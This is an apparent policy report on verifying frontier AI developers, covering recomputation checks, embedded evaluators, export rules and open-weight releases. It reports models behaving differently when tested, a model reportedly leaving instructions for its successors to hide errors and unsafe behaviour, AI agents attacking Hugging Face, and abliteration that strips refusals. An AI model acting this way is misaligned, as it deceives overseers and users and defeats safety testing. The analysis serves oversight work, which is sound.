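Inspectors then recompute part of the work. They might take the weights saved on day 40, run the declared code on the declared data, and see whether they get roughly the next saved weights. If the developer saved its weights every hour, the run has 2,400 segments. Suppose the developer invented 240 of them. By the formula for counting chips, inspectors need to recompute about 30 segments for a 95% chance of including at least one false segment. That takes 1.25% of the original computing work, or a little over ten weeks on a trusted cluster of 1,000 B200s.

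The results will not match exactly, because the same calculation can come out slightly differently when it is split across thousands of chips. The check must therefore allow small differences, which a developer could try to exploit by skipping the training and constructing weights that pass. Researchers have proposed further tests to catch such forgeries, but Baker and colleagues still list code and data designed to fool the check among the unsolved problems.

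The inspectors also have to account for all the computing time. Power meters and other sensors help them estimate how much work the site did, and they compare this with what the declared job needed. A developer can cheat by understating its efficiency. If it declares that its chips ran at 40% of their rated speed when they achieved 50%, the declared job needs only 46,400 chips. In the same 100 days, the other 11,600 could perform about 1.25 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, enough to train a second model that would itself count as a frontier model under SB 53. To detect this, inspectors must know how fast a well-run job should be and what pattern of power use it should produce, and nobody has fully worked out how to tell.

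Finally, the trusted machines test the finished model against the rules and release only a short result, perhaps just a pass or a fail.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a developer that defeated one would still face the others.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Readiness in 2025 | Main weakness |
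|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Signed records of the code, data and models a chip used | Basic features exist; a limited version of the signed records exists; the full version is an outline | Whoever holds a chip can attack its security |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Encrypted traffic, and traffic the tap cannot reach |
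| Power meters and other sensors, with recomputation | Computing work that the declaration does not explain | Simple sensors may suffice, but the analysis is unfinished | A small hidden job can fit within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything an employee knows | Ready to use | A small, loyal group may keep the secret |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Ready to use | Staff may lie convincingly |
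| National intelligence | Evidence the developer did not mean to share | In use | Others cannot easily check the evidence |

The chip features are more developed than the table may suggest. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, which lets several parties run an agreed program on their combined data without revealing their own data to each other. AISI has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run safety tests confidentially.

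Baker and colleagues nevertheless doubt that current chips could resist a determined owner. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official certification. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw in a chip they have already sold, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices such as taps and meters avoid part of this problem, because engineers can design them for security alone and attach them to existing chips, though a thorough system might need millions of these devices.

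The developer also has reason to fear the inspector's equipment. A network tap could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage, and a stolen copy of the weights could be worth more than any fine. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides examine the designs and take apart randomly chosen devices. For the trusted cluster, they propose that the inspector supply and guard the machines while the developer controls everything that leaves the room, including radio signals.

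Another conflict is over whether developers should see the test questions beforehand. A developer could use them to train its model to pass, but if it can't see them, it has to worry that they will extract its secrets. Reporting only a pass or a fail reduces the second risk, but gives the inspector little information to explain a strange result.

Some of these difficulties would be smaller for a government inspecting a company on its own territory. The two sides could more easily agree to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the inspectors could work on site. However, the company would still physically control the machines, so a domestic regulator could start with fewer protections but would still need some.

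### Research that needs only a few chips

Even a perfect version of this system would miss much of the research that makes models better. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, or with around 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in total. At 40% of their rated speed, eight H100s perform that many operations in under four days.

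Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need bigger tests, which are easier to notice.

Scher's paper is about how governments could verify a ban on certain AI research under a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. No such treaty exists, and Scher leaves open which research it should ban. The paper lists 28 verification mechanisms, which are also useful for milder rules because nearly half of them concern known organisations such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Scher orders the mechanisms within each of four groups by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits.

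| Target | Number | Highest priority | Lowest priority | Expected difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations | Research needs few chips and leaves little physical trace |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Review of code by AI | Secured workplaces without personal devices | Proving that the review always happens and that nobody can trick the reviewing AI |
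| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Chips that run only approved models | Chips that nobody monitors |
| Spread of models and knowledge | 3 | Preventing AI that can do AI research | Guarding algorithms and data | Tests cannot set an upper limit on ability, and ideas are hard to guard |

Five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. One is for world leaders to declare publicly that secret research is a serious offence. Others would be cheap but weak. A developer could have five or more employees from different divisions sign a statement that no banned research is under way, but Scher expects this to fail against a highly competent cheater.

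Scher prefers automated checks for declared developers. An AI reviewer could read all of a company's code and report to the inspector that a file contains a new training algorithm, without revealing how the algorithm works. Reviewing large training runs would also make secret research less useful. A group might invent a method on a few hidden chips, but the review would reveal the method if the group used it on a large monitored cluster.

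Scher considers undeclared data centres the hardest problem, and they would become harder to deal with if AI systems could do research without people. A secret project would then need only chips, leaving no researchers to recruit or interview. The ranking rests on one author's judgement, and nobody has tested most of the mechanisms on AI research. However, it places informants above hardware, which agrees with the history of Biopreparat and the Khan network.

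### Evaluators inside the company

Full-time auditors are second on Scher's list of ways to check declared organisations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Embedded evaluators are the nearest equivalent in AI, although they come from private organisations and need the developer's invitation.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains what embedded evaluators could add. Testing a model shortly before its release comes too late to catch trouble earlier in development, such as the Hugging Face attack. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model and what staff do after an alarm, and a tester who has only the model cannot examine those procedures.

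In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised the same. Both companies described the evaluators' access as similar to an employee's. At the end of the month they also signed the White House accord, which calls for developers to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. None of these commitments is legally binding.

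Anthropic was the first laboratory to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive it. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

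Because the architecture is excluded, METR could not carry out a full version of the review for new methods that Scher rates highly, though it can study how a model behaves and how the company responds. It is well placed to judge whether Anthropic manages its risks, but less so to judge how quickly the next model will improve.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will have a team of six inside the company for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, and plans a second assessment of the company's monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment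 Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers find problems during training.

OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

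In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the scheme does not meet the September pledge. That seems right, because an employee can follow a worrying clue into another project, while Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. The difference matters at a company with many incidents to examine. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

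### Who pays, and who may publish?

Anthropic directly pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic has also discussed pilots in which non-profits would use their own money. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it examines. Accenture would probably fail that standard because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025.

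Goodfire raises a similar question. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own staff. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining is some evidence of independence, but a company has reasons to stay on good terms with a developer that might buy it.

Non-profits that fund their own evaluations avoid this conflict but have much less money than the companies they examine. Developers also choose their evaluators, so even an independently funded evaluator may worry about not being invited back.

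Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access with different publication rights. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is in the third tier, which has the widest access and similar publication rights. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what was redacted.

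Apollo will publish two reports on OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. It can also withhold material from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo may tell readers how these limits affected its work.

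The right to describe the gaps is valuable because a reader who knows that Apollo could not check something will not mistake silence for approval. But this right does not replace the missing evidence. The same documents often contain both trade secrets and safety evidence. For example, details of how a company trained a model would help both a rival and an evaluator who wanted to know why the model deceives its users.

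### Interviews and whistleblowers

Employees can tell an evaluator where to look, so the restrictions on conversations at OpenAI have drawn much criticism. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. It also lets the company keep an accurate but embarrassing statement out of the report, although Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

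METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Interviewers can ask several people the same narrow questions and compare the answers, and a group hiding something has to keep its story consistent. Lie detectors are a poor substitute. Scher notes that the CIA and NSA require their personnel to take polygraph tests even though scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend better lie detection because governments could abuse it.

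Engineers can recognise a false declaration only if they see it, so Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff confidentially read some of what their company has told the regulator. They also propose anonymous reports, financial rewards and regular in-person meetings between inspectors and staff, so that a company cannot easily silence its employees. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

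A secret violation is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, listed 287 contributors. If 287 people knew of a serious violation and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, there would be a 94% chance of at least one report. If only 20 people knew, the chance would be 18%. The 1% is only an illustration, and colleagues influence one another's decisions, but a developer with something to hide would still have reason to keep the group small. Replacing researchers with AI would shrink the group further.

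Employees also need protection from their employer. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

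The public evidence does not show who is right. A company must be able to punish staff who leak its secrets, and the two men have an interest in presenting their dismissal as retaliation. But if employees cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, many will avoid all of them. A written rule that protects specified disclosures to named evaluators would help both sides. It would have to cover employees the company has not approved in advance, because a manager who wanted to hide a problem would not approve the employee who knew about it.

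### What a test can miss

Chip records and embedded evaluators can help establish that examiners received the right model, but the examiners may still fail to discover what it can do. They know a model can carry out a cyberattack if it completes one in a test, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have been given poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Scher therefore treats test results as a reason to investigate further, not as proof that a model is safe.

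Chance accounts for some of these failures. If a model succeeds at an attack once in every 100 attempts, an examiner who runs it 50 times has a 61% chance of seeing only failures. She needs about 300 attempts to reduce that to 5%, by the same arithmetic as for the 1,000 missing chips. An attacker who makes thousands of attempts will almost certainly succeed.

Running more tests does not help if the model recognises them and changes its behaviour. Random checks work on chips because inspecting them does not change how many are missing, but research by Apollo and OpenAI has found that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. OpenAI has also reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

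Embedded evaluators have an advantage here because they can study a model's ordinary work, where there are fewer signs that it is being tested. METR will examine records from OpenAI's training run, and Apollo will look for attempts at subversion during internal use. Both depend on the developer having recorded the behaviour, and partly on the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, which may not reveal what it is trying to do. Apollo's pilot will examine whether such reasoning would expose a model working against its developer.

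## Can oversight reach foreign developers and downloadable models?

A state can control a foreign developer only through something the developer wants from it, such as customers, chips or rented computing power. It cannot send inspectors into a laboratory in another country. Open-weight models are even harder to control, because once people have downloaded the weights, even the developer's own government cannot recall them.

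### Companies that want foreign customers

The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. A provider from outside the EU must first appoint an EU representative, who keeps the technical documentation and answers the Commission's requests. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the Commission why. Developers of open-weight models don't have to appoint a representative unless the model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* lists the main duties for systemic-risk models: evaluations, adversarial testing, cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents.

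In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, and the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. But anyone in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's best model and run them on another company's servers.

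If a provider leaves the EU, the Commission can still fine it for what it did while it was there, but collecting the fine is difficult unless the company has a subsidiary, property or paying customers in Europe. The Commission can also turn to European companies that continue to use the model. Under its 2025 guidelines, if a provider has clearly excluded the EU and a European firm builds the model into a product anyway, the firm takes on the provider's duties. Officials can then hold that firm responsible, although a small software firm could hardly test a frontier model properly.

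Excluding a company from the European market also gives Europeans only partial protection. It stops the company from selling them a dangerous model, but a criminal in another country can still use that model to attack a European hospital. The threat of exclusion is most useful while the company still wants European revenue enough to change the model.

### Companies that rent American chips

A developer with no American customers may still depend on American technology. US export law covers goods, software and technology that leave the country or change hands abroad, including many chips made elsewhere with American technology. Since October 2023, suppliers have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they are for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China.

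The 2023 rule did not specify whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the regulations did not generally cover renting, because the customer receives computing power and the chip stays where it is. Data centres in Southeast Asia built a business on such rentals. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* relays a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips in Indonesia under a deal worth about $100 million. The data centre operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

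The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control such rentals for national security reasons. It would cover a foreign person who uses a controlled item remotely over a network. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). An earlier version stalled in the Senate in 2024, and the Senate had still not passed the new one as of mid-November 2026, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to start again.

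On 16 November, before the Senate had acted, the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, released a rule on remote access to advanced chips. It requires a licence to supply the chips to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in about 20 other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if their use changes. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence. Publication is due on 19 November, so the deadline is about 17 February 2027.

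The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 of them. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives a figure of about 330 for Nvidia's more advanced chips. The example training run in the earlier section used 58,000 B200s for 100 days. The same run would take about 48 years on 330 B200s, so a developer could not train a frontier model below the threshold.

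The developer also could not lawfully spread the work over many small sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share a workload. An older test was much easier to pass. BIS had treated a Chinese company as the main user of a data centre if it took more than half of the computing power, and Nvidia reportedly told its customers not to rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. A data centre with 120,000 B200s could have rented out enough of them for the whole example run without exceeding that limit.

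The new rule depends on what suppliers know about their customers' customers. If a data centre refuses to say who uses its chips, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. This gives suppliers a reason to ask, but a front company could still give a false answer. The rule also exempts systems that only recommend products or content, so BIS has to trust or check that a data centre is not training a language model on chips reserved for recommending videos.

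### Does BIS have the power to do this?

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule. BIS had advised that providing computing power was a service its regulations did not cover, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed more authority. BIS now claims that the 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, a claim The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with some disbelief.

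BIS probably has a stronger case for chips it has yet to license, since conditions on the use of exported goods are an ordinary part of export control. It will find it harder to justify penalising data centres that rented out chips when its own advice suggested they could. The rule also may not stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States, because WilmerHale describes the licence requirement as applying to hardware going to a foreign country. The House bill would give BIS clearer authority over rentals both abroad and in the United States.

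Even a rule without loopholes would let officials deny a developer computing power but wouldn't show them what the developer was building. It could also become less effective as China makes better chips of its own. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they could buy under licence, because China was building its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) argues that controls on AI hardware may bring marginal short-term benefits but could be counterproductive overall.

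### How China supervises its own developers

Chinese developers are outside American control, but their own government supervises them closely. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has enforced rules on generative AI since August 2023. A company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had registered. A 2024 technical standard calls for companies to test each model with at least 2,000 questions and ensure that it refuses at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse.

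Most of the 31 risks in that standard concern political content, discrimination, and personal or commercial rights. A model could pass even if it were very good at finding flaws in software. China has also published a safety framework that covers weapons and loss of control over AI, but it is voluntary. The 2023 rules do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The Chinese rules, like the American ones, therefore have a gap for internal deployment, and they are even less explicit about it than California's.

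Written rules probably understate what the Chinese government can do. In November 2020, regulators stopped Ant Group, a financial technology company, from going public two days before what would have been the largest stock market listing ever. The government could surely stop a training run too, if it learned of one and wanted to. But it has encouraged open-weight AI, which helps Chinese companies win users abroad, so it may not want to stop a release that worries the US government.

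Some Chinese companies are also doing their own safety work. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has set up a team to study alignment and prepare for more capable systems. Outsiders know too little about such teams to compare them with those at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, under the Biden administration, to discuss AI risks. They began a new dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the first round, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, both sides announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026),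 are nearly identical, except that the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

Neither announcement defines "incident". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the Chinese state media account 玉渊谭天, proposed that the two sides agree on what counts as a major risk, how quickly to report it and what happens to a side that fails to report.

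Each government would also have to learn of incidents in its own country before it could tell the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both would need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report. The United States has no such federal requirement. OpenAI itself did not know for about a week that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, American officials could have used a hotline to deny ordering the attack, but for the first week they could not have said who had carried it out.

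Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in mid-November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It also concerns the two countries' armed forces, so it does not restrain private developers.

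Before the meeting, Bessent expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release, which was more relevant to developers. udn reported that the next round of the dialogue was planned for 27 November, but it is not clear from public reports whether it took place. BIS released its chip rule two days before the Shenzhen summit began. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

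A dialogue in these conditions is unlikely to produce inspections. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A working incident channel would achieve much less than a treaty, but it could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

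Restricting a closed model can be pointless if an open-weight model can do the same things. Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by how long they take to match a closed model's performance after its release.

| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models and the best models overall, on an index that combines many benchmarks | About 3 months on average |
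| AISI, December 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, using outside data on general performance | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Chinese and American models, on the same index as before | 7 months on average since 2023 |
| Mozilla, September 2026, as reported by Tom's Hardware | Leading closed American models and open-weight competitors | Just over 4 months |

Epoch AI's seven-month figure compares countries rather than open and closed models, though most of the leading Chinese models at the time had open weights. Three of the four estimates are about a year old. None measures dangerous capabilities directly, and a model can catch up on mathematics and general knowledge while remaining well behind at cyberattacks, or the other way round.

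If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one with general ability similar to that of Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, would appear between early October 2026 and early January 2027. Even if the Commerce Department had banned Fable 5 permanently instead of for 18 days, people would have had to wait only until then for a model that strong. In general, if the lag is L months and the government acts t months after release, the restriction can delay access to that level of ability by about L − t months, so a ban imposed after five months may not delay access at all.

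A delay of a few months can still be valuable. When Anthropic gives Mythos only to vetted defenders, the defenders have roughly four to seven months to find and repair flaws before attackers can download a comparable model. That is enough time to fix a web browser, which updates itself, but perhaps not the control system of a power station.

The restriction itself might also lengthen the lag, because developers that train on a closed model's answers (distillation) would lose that source of data. The size of this effect is hard to estimate, since nobody outside these companies knows how much they rely on distillation.

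### Should governments restrict open-weight releases?

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the control regulators have over a closed model. The developer can no longer see who uses the model, withdraw it after an incident or improve its filters. Users can also remove its refusals, a process called abliteration. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told Tom's Hardware that this adds no new ability but makes a model answer questions it previously refused. A safety test of the published version therefore reveals little about the version an attacker would run. Testers need to remove the refusals first and then test what the model can do.

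Critics of restrictions suspect the largest companies want to protect their sales. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned American policymakers about Chinese open-weight models, which are cheaper than their own. Kristy Loke of King's College London called the timing of the two companies' calls to slow AI development "very suspicious", although she believes they also have real safety concerns. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

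OpenAI and Anthropic have a conflict of interest because they can profit from their warnings, but the warnings may still be correct. The conflict is a good reason for somebody else to decide which models are too dangerous to publish, and to apply the same test to American and Chinese models.

Defenders of open weights also point to their use in security. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines, without sending details of its network to a supplier or waiting for Anthropic to approve its access to Mythos. Researchers can study the model's internal workings. Some argue that removing a model's refusals helps them understand it, which Flick thinks is plausible but not enough to outweigh the misuse. The defensive argument is fairly strong for cyberattacks, because defenders can use the same ability as attackers to find flaws, and then repair them. It is much weaker for biological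 weapons, because there is no equivalent of a software update to protect people.

The argument about power is harder to answer. If the best models stay closed, a few companies and the governments that can pressure them decide who may use those models. The June order cut off every Fable 5 customer, including Americans who had done nothing wrong. Nobody could have done that to people running an open-weight model on their own computers. But open weights protect users equally well from a government with a good reason to act. They also do little to spread the power to build the next model, because building it still takes tens of thousands of chips.

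A restriction in one country would have limited effect. If the United States banned open-weight releases by its own companies, users could download Chinese models instead, and American developers would lose influence over how people build on open models. US export controls generally don't cover published software, and the short-lived January 2025 rule on model weights covered only closed models. But an international agreement would not need many members to work, because very few countries have developers anywhere near the frontier. An agreement between the United States and China alone could achieve most of the effect.

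These arguments favour restricting only a few models, chosen by what they can do. A developer could reasonably publish a model that is good at finding software flaws once defenders have had an equivalent for some months, since the main flaws it can find may be gone by then. A model that helps a beginner make a known biological weapon does not become safer with time. Developers can make such models less dangerous by leaving the relevant biology out of the training data, so less is revealed once someone removes the refusals. This does not work well for cyberattacks, because a model that writes good software has already learned much of what an attacker needs.

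## Which rules would bring private developers under effective oversight?

Of the main American proposals, only the draft SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test a dangerous model before its developer starts using it internally. The others rely on companies policing themselves, on outside auditors, or on a licence required only for releasing a model. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law.

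The table compares five texts. Its entries on the three federal bills mostly follow Hashim and colleagues. All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

| | Who examines | When | Against what standard | Power to stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company's own team and an auditor it hires | During training and use | The company's own controls | None | Signed in September; voluntary |
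| Illinois SB 315 | An outside auditor | In audits of the company | No state safety standard | None through the audit | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | Through continuing assessments | No binding federal standard | The government can block dangerous models | Summary published in November; July version in a House committee |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Before release | The regulator's approval | No release without approval | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
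| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Before internal use and before release | Government safety standards | The Commerce Secretary can block a release or order an emergency halt | Discussion draft |

An independent verification organisation is a private body with a government licence to examine developers.

### Self-policing

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the one-page accord as having four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team makes sure the monitoring works. An outside auditor checks both, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

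The companies agreed on dates with the administration on 3 December. They will form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA (2026). The companies say only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January.

A signatory that does nothing will not break any law. The accord sets no penalty and says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its steps into law. The president could criticise the company or steer government contracts elsewhere. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive their customers, so falsely claiming to have an auditor would be riskier for a company than openly missing the deadline.

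The accord may still help, because an auditor can find a broken monitoring system that the company would want to repair. But the auditor reports to the board, so the only people who learn of a dangerous model are those who would lose most from stopping it. Competition adds to the problem. Senator Adam Schiff argues in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* that a company that puts safety first risks falling behind rivals that don't. A binding rule reduces this risk by holding every company to the same requirements, while a voluntary accord works only as long as every signatory keeps to it.

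Voluntary cooperation also has a legal problem, because the signatories plan to meet regularly to establish standards and competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow development.

### Mandatory audits

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires frontier developers to undergo outside audits, which is its main addition to what the California and New York laws cover. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws together, as all of them address transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

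Hashim, in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, wrote that the passage of Illinois's SB 315 made third-party audits the least that safety advocates would accept in a federal deal. The Illinois law requires an audit but does not set a safety level that models must meet. Hashim wrote that states could next accredit auditors, set safety standards and require outside tests of models. California took the first of these steps in October with laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors.

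The value of an audit depends on whether it checks that a company follows its safety framework or that the framework is adequate. If a framework calls for a test of models' hacking ability every six months, an auditor checking compliance only has to confirm that the tests took place, while one checking adequacy can object that a model may change a great deal in six months. The original FRONTIER Act used both kinds of audit. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, large developers would have needed a certificate that they complied with their chosen framework, and a licensed verification organisation would have judged whether the safety practices of very large developers were good enough.

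Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced that version on 23 July as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan published a section-by-section summary of a revised bill on 19 November, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined her. The biggest change is that the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in force. The July bill would have brought the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

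Supporters of the FRONTIER Act see its lack of fixed standards as an advantage. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues in Capitol Releases that AI changes too fast for detailed rules and that verifiers should compete and be held accountable for real-world results. This approach could work for frequent, visible failures, which would soon ruin a careless verifier's reputation. The argument is less convincing for rare disasters, because a careless verifier could go years without one and charge less than its competitors in the meantime.

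### Licensing before release

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The act would require a company to have an advanced model examined by an independent verification organisation, and then to get approval, before releasing it.

Licensing requires a company to satisfy the regulator before it releases a model, so a model that nobody has examined stays off the market. When officials have only an emergency power, a release goes ahead unless they find a danger in time.

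Requiring approval before release delays models, and the delays grow if the regulator has too few staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a similar proposal for compulsory testing and concluded that the government could enforce the requirement only as far as its testing centre had capacity. An overloaded regulator has to either hold up safe models or approve models it has barely examined, and companies will press for approval.

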